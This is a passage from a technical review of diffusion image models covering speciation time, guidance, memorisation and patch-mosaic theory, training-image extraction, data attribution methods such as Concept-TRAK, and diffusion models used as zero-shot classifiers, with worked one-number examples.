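In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) started from pure noise instead and looked for what they call the speciation time, when a sample's class is settled. They ran generation part of the way, copied the unfinished picture, and let the two copies continue with different random noise. With two equally likely classes, the copies end in the same class only half the time if the class was still open when the picture was copied, and nearly always if it was already settled.

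The theory predicts the speciation time from the training pictures alone. Let Λ be the variance of the pictures along the direction in which they vary most, which the theory assumes is the direction that separates the two classes. Speciation happens when the noise is about as strong as this variation:

σ² ≈ Λ

In the one-number example, the variance of all the pictures together is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so speciation happens at σ ≈ 1.1. This matches the table above, where the probability of class A rises most between σ = 10 and σ = 0.5.

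The researchers tested the formula on five sets of real pictures, each with two classes, and used a classifier to check which class each copy ended up in. The predicted times matched the results well. For ImageNet's pandas and seashores, the variance Λ was 3.05 in pictures of 16 by 16 pixels and 12.11 in pictures of 32 by 32. Four times as many pixels gave about four times the variance, so the class is settled at twice the noise level in the larger pictures, roughly σ = 3.5 instead of 1.7. More pixels provide more evidence about the class, so more noise is needed to hide it.

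Pandas and seashores are an easy pair, since they differ in overall colour and brightness. Two breeds of dog differ much less, and a sample would presumably settle on "dog" well before it settled on a breed. Biroli and colleagues say that their analysis extends to subclasses, but their tests used only two classes at a time. They also point out a risk in the stage before speciation. If the denoiser's predictions there are too smooth, the model may produce realistic pictures but get the proportions of the classes wrong. (In their theory, a sample can later collapse onto a single training picture, which belongs to the next section.)

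Later work found speciation in other kinds of diffusion model. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same stages in models of discrete rather than continuous data. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates that, in models that generate two linked kinds of data, the time at which a sample commits to a category depends on the strength of the link.

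### Peaks as prototypes

If classes blur together as noise rises, the way they blur may show how the model groups pictures. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, looked for evidence of this grouping in the modes of the noisy distributions. A mode is a local peak, a picture more probable than any slight variation of it.

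In the one-number example, the distribution of noisy values has two peaks, one for each class, when σ is below about 0.87. Above that, the peaks merge into one at 0. To find peaks in a trained model, Wang and colleagues start from a noisy copy of a picture and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that makes it more probable. They get that direction from the denoiser, because the slope of the log probability is (prediction − noisy picture) / σ². At a peak the slope is zero, so the denoiser's prediction equals the picture, which is why the peaks look clean instead of noisy.

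In a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, the peaks at low noise levels resembled individual items. As the noise rose, they merged into broader types of garment and finally into shapes that roughly matched the classes. Wang and colleagues interpret the peaks as a hierarchy of concept prototypes, but their evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measure of how well the groups match the labels.

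To test whether the peaks are useful, they trained a model on coloured digits with 120 combinations of digit, digit colour and background, and left out another 40. Given one picture of a missing combination, the method found nearby peaks at several noise levels, combined three of them, and generated new pictures from the result. It scored 63% for realism and coverage of the missing combination, compared with 6.5% for the closest combination in the training set. On portraits it scored only 15.6%, below the 20.2% from generating pictures close to the given one, although further training on the method's own output raised the score to 24.7%. The method also failed on a white background, which was far from the dark ones in training.

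The word "prototype" suits some peaks better than others. In the one-number example, the single peak at high noise is at 0, which is a rare value in both classes. Wang and colleagues' argument that peaks resemble real pictures applies only when neighbouring peaks are far apart compared with the noise, and they aren't at the noise levels where classes merge.

### Classifier guidance

A label alone often has too weak an effect on the picture. Developers strengthen it with guidance, and the earlier form of guidance used a classifier. By Bayes' rule, for an ideal denoiser and classifier:

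prediction with label = prediction without label + σ² × gradient of log p(label | noisy picture)

The gradient gives the change to each pixel that would most increase the classifier's confidence in the label. In the one-number example at σ = 1 and a noisy value of 0, the gradient for "A" is 0.8 and the prediction without a label is 0. Their sum is 0.8, which is also the denoiser's prediction for "A".

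*The Uncanny Valley* (2024), a review, describes how Dhariwal and Nichol put this into practice in 2021. They trained a classifier on noisy images, since an ordinary classifier is not trained on them, and added its gradient at every step of generation. Multiplying the gradient by a number above 1 gives the label more weight than Bayes' rule would.

The method inherits the weaknesses of classifiers. As *Generative Models* points out, a classifier can predict the label while using little of the picture. If it recognises dogs partly by the grass around them, its gradient will tend to add grass.

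### Classifier-free guidance

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, removed the need for a separate classifier. It relies on the blank labels that developers mix into training, which Wang and colleagues, for example, use 10% of the time. In models that work from captions, the blank is usually the encoding of an empty caption, as *DiG-IN* (2023) describes. At each step, the program combines the network's predictions with and without the label:

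guided prediction = prediction without label + w × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

The label has no effect at w = 0 and its ordinary effect at w = 1. At higher values, the program exaggerates that effect. Some papers assign a strength of 0 to the ordinary labelled prediction, so their strength of 2 is w = 3 in this formula.

The difference in brackets is the classifier gradient from before, multiplied by σ². *All but One* (2023) gives the equivalent formula for noise predictions. A diffusion model run with and without its label therefore acts as an implicit classifier, without separate training. This classifier has to account for the whole picture to lower the denoising error, and *Generative Models* attributes the better image quality in practice to this.

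*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) explains that users can also replace the blank caption with a negative prompt, which describes something they do not want. The program then pushes each prediction away from that prompt. Users of Illustrious can suppress an unwanted tag this way.

### Why guided pictures look more typical

In the one-number example at σ = 1 and a noisy value of 0, the predictions are 0 without a label and 0.8 with the label "A". With w = 3, the guided prediction is 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, far above class A's mean of 1.

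This overshoot applies to a single step, and the final sample is much less extreme. Halving the noise level moves the value to 2.4 + 0.5 × (0 − 2.4) = 1.2. At 1.2 the class is clear, the two predictions are nearly equal, and the guided prediction is only 1.12.

The next table shows the final samples when generation starts at very high noise and takes very small steps. The first column gives the starting noise in standard deviations from its average.

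| Starting noise | Final value, label alone (w = 1) | Final value, guidance (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Guidance shrinks the range of the samples from 2.0 to about 1.2, so they are less varied, and nearly all of them end above the class mean. If the number stood for redness, almost every guided picture would be redder than the average picture in its class, which is how oversaturated colours can arise. The starting point that would have ended at 0 without guidance, on the border between the classes, moves the most. Guided pictures look typical partly because guidance removes the ambiguous members of the class.

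In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) found the same tendency in experiments. Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both push samples away from the borders between classes, where the label's effect is hardest to learn. This may explain why guidance improves quality as well as strengthening the label's effect, since it keeps samples out of the regions where the model's predictions are least reliable.

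At each noise level, the guided prediction follows from a formula of the form p(x|y)^w · p(x)^(1 − w), which favours pictures that fit the label much better than they fit the data in general. But Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that the finished samples do not follow this distribution under either of two common ways of taking the steps. They show that guidance is closer to alternating between removing noise and sharpening the picture towards the label, so the result depends on the steps taken as well as on w.

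### Splitting guidance into parts

Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that pictures generated without guidance for different labels often shared similar structures and lacked distinctive features of their class. They attribute this partly to pictures in different classes varying in much the same ways, for example in how the foreground differs from the background.

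To analyse the effect of guidance, they replaced the network with the best linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and the variation of the training pictures. For any deviation from the mean, this denoiser attributes a share to the picture and the rest to noise:

share = variance / (variance + σ²)

The label's effect on the prediction then splits exactly into two terms. *Towards Understanding the Mechanism of CFG*, a poster on the same work, gives the version for whole pictures. For one number it is:

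difference = (1 − overall share) × (class mean − overall mean) + (class share − overall share) × (noisy value − class mean)

The first term shifts the prediction towards the class mean. In the one-number example at σ = 1, the share is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 for class A and 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.56 for all pictures together. At a noisy value of 0, the first term is (1 − 0.56) × 1 = 0.44 and the second is (0.2 − 0.56) × (0 − 1) = 0.36. They add up to the 0.8 found earlier.

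The second term has a negative part and a positive part, depending on the sign of the factor (class share − overall share). The factor is negative for patterns that vary less within the class than in the whole dataset. Guidance then suppresses the variation and pulls the picture closer to the class mean, as in the example. The factor is positive for patterns that vary more within the class, and guidance then amplifies the variation. Suppose a stripe pattern has a variance of 4 among zebras and 1 among all pictures, with the same mean in both. At σ = 1 the shares are 0.8 and 0.5. If the noisy picture contains the pattern at a strength of 1, the label alone gives a prediction of 0.8, while guidance with w = 3 gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.4.

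Li and colleagues tested each part separately. The mean shift moved samples towards the class average, the positive part strengthened features specific to the class, and the negative part suppressed features common to the whole dataset. The mean shift and the negative part probably account for much of the lost variety, since both move samples from different starting points towards the same average.

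In real diffusion models, guidance from the linear formula had much the same effect as ordinary guidance at high and moderate noise levels. The linear denoiser's predictions stayed close to the network's from σ = 80 down to about σ = 4, then diverged at lower noise, where realistic content forms. For those lower levels, the researchers replaced the fixed variances with measurements of how the network's prediction responds to small changes in its input, and again found similar effects. The evidence for this account is therefore stronger for a picture's broad structure and colours than for its details, and a similar effect doesn't prove that the network performs the same calculation.

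### Keeping more variety

The simplest way to recover lost variety is to lower w, but this weakens the match to the label. Researchers have tried to improve this trade-off by changing when guidance acts or what it pushes towards.

*Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) checks each predicted clean picture with an ordinary classifier. The program steers away from features of a wrong class until the probability of the requested class passes a threshold. Stopping guidance at that point would preserve little variety in the one-number example, because the labelled and unlabelled predictions have nearly converged by then. It would probably preserve more in real pictures, where the two predictions can still differ in details after the class is clear.

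A fixed w also does not account for how much the gap between the two predictions changes during generation. *C²FG* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues) derives upper limits on this gap at each noise level and argues that these explain the shortcomings of a constant weight.

Oversaturation needs a different correction. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2025) split the change that guidance makes to the prediction into a part parallel to the prediction and a part at right angles to it. The parallel part only scales the prediction up. If two pixels have predicted values of 0.8 and 0.4, adding 0.4 and 0.2 gives 1.2 and 0.6. The pattern is the same, but the contrast is higher and the first pixel is now above the maximum of 1. Weakening the parallel part can therefore reduce the excess contrast without removing the features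 that guidance adds.

*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a way to generate unusual members of a class. One classifier gradient pulls the sample towards a different class while another keeps it recognisable as a member of its own, which moves it into a part of the class with few training pictures. This can produce dogs that ordinary guidance would rarely generate. It may also produce dogs with some features of a cat, because the model assigns low probability to both rare animals and impossible ones.

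## How generated images relate to the training images

Training pushes a denoiser to output the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced a given noisy one. Because the training set is finite, a denoiser that did this perfectly would average only training pictures and end up reproducing them. Yet image generators mostly make pictures that were not in their training sets. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality must come from a failure to reach the training objective. That conclusion alone does not explain why the failure produces plausible new images instead of nonsense.

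### Why a perfect denoiser copies

For a finite training set, the perfect prediction is a weighted average of the training pictures:

prediction = sum of (weight × training picture)

Each training picture's weight is proportional to e^(−d² / 2σ²), where d is its distance from the noisy picture, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the training set consists of three pictures of one number each, 0.2, 1.0 and 2.4, and the noisy value is 0.9.

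| Noise level σ | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 1.0 | Weight of 2.4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 37% | 28% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 1.00 |

At high noise the prediction is a blend of training pictures, but at low noise almost all the weight falls on the nearest one. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to feedback, in which moving closer to a training picture raises its weight, which pulls the sample closer still. Biroli and colleagues found this collapse onto a single training picture in their theory.

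*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the perfect denoiser copies its training pictures unless the number of pictures grows exponentially with the number of values in each one. No real dataset comes close to that size, so in practice adding more data does not prevent the copying.

Duplicating a picture increases its weight in this sum. If the training set had 100 copies of 2.4, its weight at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1% to 45%, although 1.0 is much closer to the noisy value.

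*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) summarises experiments in which separately trained models started from the same noise and produced nearly identical pictures. This happened across different network designs, and even when the models were trained on parts of a dataset that shared no pictures. Models with no training pictures in common cannot produce the same picture by copying, so they must be departing from the perfect denoiser in the same way.

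### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli explain the departure by two limits on convolutional networks. One is locality: the prediction for a pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it. The other is equivariance: because the network applies the same weights everywhere, shifting the input just shifts the output. They then derived the best possible denoiser under these limits:

- With equivariance alone, the denoiser averages over every training picture in every shifted position. It can produce only shifted copies.
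- With locality alone, it computes a separate average for each pixel. The weights depend on how well the patch around the pixel matches the patch at the same place in each training picture.
- With both, it compares each patch with training patches from any position.

When locality applies, distant parts of a generated image can match different training images, so one dog's ear can appear with another dog's tail. Each pixel ends up equal to the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

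In the simplest example, the training set has two pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white. A perfect denoiser could generate only those two. A local denoiser with patches of 3 by 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. It can generate stripes two pixels wide, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one, but not stripes one pixel wide. The number of pictures it can generate grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

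#### How well the formula predicts real networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained small convolutional models on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. They gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the final images. The formula has no trained weights, and they fitted only the patch size at each noise level, which they measured in the networks. The patch size was large early in generation and shrank to less than about five pixels near the end.

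The comparison used r², which is 1 when the formula predicts the picture exactly. The paper's abstract gives a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matched network on each dataset, while the detailed results range from 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the network and dataset. These values are very high for predictions of individual pictures, although large areas of light and dark probably contribute more to the score than fine details.

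The clothing models sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often reproduced these mistakes from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are too small to contain the whole garment, so the prediction for one trouser leg cannot depend on how many others there are.

#### Attention and large generators

Attention layers break the assumption of locality because they combine information from distant parts of a picture. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with an existing CIFAR-10 model that has such layers, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 that the perfect denoiser achieved on the same pictures. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to turn the formula's jumble of patches into a recognisable object, often by separating it from a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative theory of this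 to future work.

Large text-to-image generators differ more from the models the theory describes, because they rely heavily on attention, usually work on compressed pictures and follow captions. Kamb and Ganguli did not test any. The prediction would also be difficult to calculate, because the formula requires a sum over every patch in the training data, as Neogi and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*. That sum would be enormous for a billion pictures. Patch mosaics therefore explain small convolutional models well, but explain a system such as Stable Diffusion 3 at most partially.

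### Where locality comes from

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) measured how much each output pixel changes when an input pixel changes. At very low noise, each output pixel depended almost entirely on the input pixel at the same position, and as the noise increased, it depended on a wider area of the input. The perfect denoiser, by contrast, responds to changes anywhere in the picture.

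Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that networks learn to rely on nearby pixels from the training images, not because of their design. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly related and distant ones much less so, which makes nearby pixels the most useful for removing noise. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, the best linear denoiser shows the same pattern as trained networks. It relies on nearby pixels for ordinary photographs but on distant ones for aligned portraits, where the position of one eye helps to predict the other. The survey also reports that imperceptible changes to the training images altered which pixels a network used while its design stayed the same, which is good evidence that the data matter.

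In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) varied the network instead of the data, training different versions of one convolutional design, the U-Net, on the same 1,000 portraits. A U-Net shrinks the picture in several stages and then enlarges it again. Each extra stage lets the network use a larger area of the picture to predict each pixel.

| Change to the network | Generated pictures |
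|---|---|
| Four shrinking stages | Mostly copies of training portraits |
| Three stages (the usual setting) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Two stages | Badly distorted faces |
| Three stages, fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three stages, edges that wrap around | Faces that ignore position |

Neither patch size nor the training pictures alone can explain the results. The last three-stage versions have the same patch size as the usual network but produce very different pictures, and every version was trained on the same pictures. Levine and Weiss argue that a diffusion model succeeds only when its design suits the kind of picture it must make. Their comparison rests mainly on example pictures from a very small training set, but it is hard to dismiss the fact that adding one stage changed the output from new faces to copies.

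The competing explanations also work well together. The survey reports that putting the locality measured from the data into Kamb and Ganguli's formula gives the most accurate formula of this type so far. Niedoba and colleagues further improved the predictions of such formulas by replacing hard-edged patches with gradually fading weights fitted to a trained network. However, the fitted formula is no longer a theory derived from the network's design or the data alone.

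### Two training times

Even a network that can copy its training set may not do so until late in training. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale portraits, each 32 by 32 pixels. During training, they regularly checked the quality of the generated faces and how many were copies. They counted a face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

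The model began to generate good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training pictures. It began to produce copies after about 300 steps for each picture in the training set, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and almost 10 million for 32,768. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer interval in which to stop training, after the pictures become good and before copying begins. By the same arithmetic, the two times would coincide at about 330 pictures, and a smaller set would leave no such interval.

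Networks trained on more pictures begin copying later, even when they see each picture equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its pictures the same number of times. This rules out the explanation that the delay occurs because a larger set takes longer to go through.

Their explanation is that the perfect denoiser for a large training set is very irregular at low noise, because its prediction jumps whenever the nearest training picture changes. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation is close to the best denoiser for faces in general. Fitting the jumps takes much longer. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two times mathematically in a simplified two-layer network, which supports the explanation.

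Wider networks reached both stages sooner. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent all the jumps and does not memorise, however long it trains. The experiments used networks with 1 to 16 million weights, far smaller than a commercial generator, and a simpler optimiser than most developers use. With the common optimiser Adam, the researchers saw both stages again on artificial data, but after far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per picture therefore does not apply to other models.

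A network can also learn in the reverse order. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a small diffusion transformer to do sums with pictures of letters. The letters A to W stood for 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others, starting again from 0 after 22. When each letter had one fixed picture, the model soon got the training sums right but did hardly better than chance on new ones. Much later, it abruptly became almost perfect on the new sums too.

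This is consistent with the result for faces because the tasks define success differently. A new face only has to look like a face, so a smooth approximation is enough, but the letter model had to apply an exact rule to pairs it had not seen. A generator could therefore make original pictures for a long time before it learned a strict rule about them, such as how many legs a dog has.

### Copies that researchers have extracted

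The best-known evidence that large generators memorise training images dates from 2022 and 2023. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers first showed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce training content. Carlini and colleagues introduced a systematic attack in 2023. They chose captions from heavily duplicated training images, generated many images for each caption and looked for near-duplicates among them. If different starting noise keeps leading to the same image, the model has probably memorised it. Carlini's team then ran further tests to confirm the copies.

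*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, reports that the attack recovered more than a thousand training pictures, including portraits and company logos. This number is a poor guide to how often an ordinary prompt produces a copy, because the attack on Stable Diffusion used captions selected as the most likely to work. More pictures may have been memorised, since the attack could miss those whose captions it never used.

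According to the survey, Carlini and colleagues found a clear correlation between how often a picture was duplicated and how easily they could extract it, and removing duplicates reduced memorisation. That is one reason developers now remove near-copies before training. This is compatible with the result of Bonnaire and colleagues, who studied a delay that affects all the pictures in a set. A picture with 100 copies contributes more to the training loss than others in the same set, so fitting it exactly reduces the loss more.

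Duplicate training images are only part of the cause of copying. A follow-up study in 2023, also described in *Cyclic Denoising*, found that captions were about as important. Copying was common in models that take text and much rarer in models that don't. The denoising objective may explain this difference. The perfect prediction for the caption "a dog" averages over many dogs, but if a long caption belongs to only one training picture, the average contains only that picture, even at high noise. Detailed captions may therefore create a risk of copying even without duplicates, although a text encoder that gives similar captions similar embeddings should reduce it.

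More recent work tries to find where copying originates inside the model. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces copying to the caption's embeddings. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces it to a few attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, and proposes suppressing them. Both accounts could be right if those heads pass information from the caption to the image. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of memorization in text-to-image models.

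The best-known counts of training images extracted from image generators come from models of the early 2020s. Current generators differ in their data, captions and design, so those counts can't be used to estimate how many training images they reproduce. For closed generators, outsiders usually cannot check whether an image that appears to have been copied was in the training set.

#### Do models store their training images?

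Neither storing training images, as critics sometimes say, nor learning only concepts, as defenders reply, accurately describes what a whole image generator does.

A generator with a few billion weights, trained on a billion pictures, has only a few weights per picture, so it cannot store all the pictures in recoverable form. Models trained on different photographs can also produce nearly the same picture, which is strong evidence that much of what a network learns comes from regularities across many pictures.

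If a caption and random noise reliably produce a near-copy of a photograph, the model's weights must contain most of the information needed to reconstruct it. It is reasonable to call this "storage", even though no file inside the model holds the photograph. For such photographs, the model has learned more than concepts.

Many outputs probably lie between these cases. In the patch-mosaic theory, an image can be new as a whole while every small part closely matches some training patch. A search for copies of whole images would find nothing, even though the image depends heavily on particular training images.

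### Tracing an output to training pictures

When a picture is not a copy, people may still want to know which training pictures were responsible for it. Artists may want credit or payment, and developers may want to find the source of a fault. Attribution methods try to estimate this by asking what would have happened without a particular picture:

influence = result from the model trained on everything − result from the model trained without the picture

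A training image's influence on a generated picture can be defined as the difference in some result between a model trained with that image and one trained without it. The result might be the model's denoising error on the generated picture. *GUDA* (2026) applies the same definition to groups, such as all the pictures in one class or artistic style, by comparing a model trained with the group to one trained without it.

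Applying this definition directly to 100 million pictures would require 100 million further training runs. Removing one picture would also usually change the model so little that random differences between runs could hide the effect. Researchers therefore retrain mainly to check methods that need less computation. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) describes one such check. For each of 20 generated pictures, the researchers identified the 2% of the training data that a method ranked as most influential. To save time, they removed all 20 sets together, up to 40% of the data, then retrained from scratch and tested whether the new model could still generate the pictures. They did this six times with different networks and random starting values.

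#### Influence from gradients

Influence functions estimate how much a training image affected a generated image, without retraining the model. They compare the gradients of the model's loss on the two images. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the training image also lowers the loss on the generated one. The dot product of the gradients measures this effect.

The method also has to correct for how much the rest of the training set limits each weight's movement when a picture is removed. Suppose a model has two weights and the generated picture's gradient is (1, 0.5). Training picture A has the gradient (2, 1), and B has (0, 3). The uncorrected scores are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for A and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 for B. Suppose also that the total loss curves four times as sharply in the first weight as in the second, so that removing a picture moves the first weight only a quarter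 as far. Dividing the first product in each sum by 4 lowers A's score to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and leaves B's at 1.5, which makes B the more influential picture.

For a real generator, each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and the table of curvatures has the square of that number. TRAK, a method from 2023, makes the calculation manageable by multiplying every gradient by the same random grid of numbers, which turns it into a much shorter list. This compression roughly preserves how well two lists match. The short lists for the training pictures can be computed once and reused for many generated pictures.

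Estimating which training images influenced a generated image can still take a lot of storage or time. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that one gradient-based method needed 30 GB to store the gradients for a 19 GB set of training pictures. Methods based on unlearning, which adjust a trained model as if to forget a picture, performed best in the paper's retraining tests but took hours.

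Diffusion models also have noisy gradients, because the loss depends on the random noise added to the picture. A variant called D-TRAK replaces the usual loss with the squared size of the predicted noise, which its developers found more reliable. Another, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), estimates how the model's predictions would differ without a given training picture (*SurrogateSHAP*, 2026).

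People can easily overrate these methods by looking at their results, because a convincing match between a training picture and the output is weak evidence that the picture influenced it. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared the training pictures that various methods ranked highest for a generated car. Networks that searched for similar-looking pictures without using the generator also returned mostly cars, but they did relatively poorly when the researchers tested the effect of removing the selected pictures.

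### Concept-TRAK

Someone who owns the rights to Pikachu and finds a generated pencil drawing of the character will care about the character more than the pencil. Ordinary attribution considers the whole picture and may return other pencil drawings. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, adapted TRAK to trace one concept at a time. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the denoiser on a noisy picture with two captions, "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference between the predictions represents the contribution of "Pikachu", much like the difference that guidance exaggerates.
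2. Compute the gradient of the weights for pushing the prediction further in that direction.
3. For each training picture, find the change in prediction that would bring the result closer to that picture, and compute the gradient for this change.
4. Produce the noisy versions of the training pictures by running generation backwards instead of adding random noise, so that the gradients do not vary by chance.
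5. Scale the gradient at every noise level to the same length, so that no single level dominates.
6. Compress the gradients, correct for curvature as in TRAK, and rank the training pictures by how well their gradients match the one for "Pikachu".

The method has a local and a global version. The local version uses the noisy pictures produced while generating one image, so for a generated bulldog it tends to find training pictures of bulldogs. The global version uses many generated pictures and looks for training pictures that influenced the concept in general.

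#### The tests

Park and colleagues trained a model on red and blue triangles and circles, leaving out red triangles. They then generated pictures of every combination and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training pictures had the right shape or colour. For a second test, they used portraits that varied in three attributes, "eyeglasses", "male" and "smiling", and left out every portrait that had all three. The table gives the average share of correct pictures among the top ten.

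| Method | Shapes, combinations in training | Shapes, red triangles | Portraits, combinations in training | Portraits, missing combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

When the training set contained the whole combination, finding similar pictures was enough, and DAS did as well as Concept-TRAK or slightly better. For red triangles, DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles, so they always matched the shape but never the colour. Concept-TRAK scored 0.80 for shape and 0.90 for colour. But it was given the target concept, while the other methods ranked training pictures for the generated image as a whole. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods were not designed for this task.

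In the third test, the researchers used textual inversion to teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 new words from example photographs, generated pictures with those words, and tried to find the example photographs among 100,000 pictures from LAION. They added the parts of their method to TRAK one by one, using 48 samples. The score is the share of example photographs that appeared in the top ten.

| Version | Score |
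|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.04 |
| With the concept gradient | 0.261 |
| With the new training-picture gradient as well | 0.335 |
| With backwards generation as well | 0.564 |
| With equal gradient lengths as well | 0.955 |

The two gradients designed for concepts account for less than a third of the total gain. The largest improvement came from equalising gradient lengths, which has nothing to do with concepts. But the parts may depend on one another, so adding them in a different order could give different gains.

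#### What a trace explains

These tests measure whether the method finds pictures that contain the right concept. None of them removes the pictures and retrains the model. A search for the label "red" would get a perfect score for colour in the first test without examining the model. The test with new words has a firmer basis, because the example photographs certainly determined the new word's vector. But textual inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged, so success in this test does not show that the method can find which original training pictures taught the model to draw a dog.

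Park and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary prompts. For "a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square", it separately retrieved teddy bears, skateboards and pictures of Times Square. The search covered 100,000 LAION pictures, a tiny part of the collection, so it probably missed the most influential ones.

A developer can use an accurate ranking of training pictures to decide which ones to remove, and an artist can use it to see whose work contributed to a style. The ranking does not show which property of those pictures the model used. Suppose the highest-ranked pictures for "dog" all show terriers on lawns. The model may have learned the muzzle, the fur or the grass from them, and the ranking would look the same in each case.

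Ranking training images one at a time by influence can also miss the cause of an output. If a photograph appears 100 times in the training set and the model reproduces it, removing any single copy would change almost nothing, so each copy would have an influence close to zero. Removing all 100, however, would make the output disappear.

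## Testing what a generator has learned about its categories

Generated pictures are a weak test of what a diffusion model has learned about a category. A model may draw a rare animal badly because of unlucky starting noise, and guidance hides some of the variety the model could produce. Researchers can also use Bayes' rule to classify real photographs with the model, without further training, by measuring how well it removes noise from a photograph given each label, such as "dog" or "cat".

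### Classifying by removing noise

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, introduced this method as Diffusion Classifier. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, described a similar one the same year. It has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the photograph.
2. Run the denoiser once for each label and record the squared error of each noise estimate.
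3. Repeat with new noise at other noise levels.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

A lower error stands for a higher probability, so the formula needs a minus sign:

log p(x|y) ≈ constant − average error under label y

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak correctly choose the label with the lowest error, but their formula omits the minus sign.

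In the one-number example, suppose the picture is 0.9, σ is 1 and the noise draw is 0.5, so the noisy value is 1.4. With the label "A", the denoiser predicts a clean picture of 1.08, which implies noise of 0.32 and a squared error of 0.18², or about 0.03. With the label "B", it predicts −0.52, which implies noise of 1.92 and a squared error of about 2.02, so the classifier chooses A, the label with the smaller error.

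A single noise draw can give the wrong class when a picture is close to the border between classes. A picture of 0.1 is about twice as probable under A as under B, but the same noise draw gives errors of 0.67 for A and 0.61 for B, which wrongly favours B. About a third of single draws at this noise level would give the wrong answer. Over many draws, the errors average 0.56 for A and 0.81 for B, so averaging gives the right answer, A.

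Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reduce the number of draws they need by using the same noise for every label. The answer depends only on the gap between the labels' errors. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, the error varied widely from one draw to the next, but the gap between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", another white breed, was much steadier.

In tests on pet photographs at one noise level at a time, accuracy was highest near the middle of the range. The one-number example suggests why. For the picture 0.9, the average gap between the two errors is 0.5 at σ = 0.1, 3.6 at σ = 0.5, 2.3 at σ = 1 and 0.04 at σ = 10. The gap is small at low noise because the denoiser can nearly recover the picture whatever the label is. At high noise, a wrong label changes the predicted picture a great deal, but the change is small compared with the noise. A real network's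 errors can easily hide a small gap.

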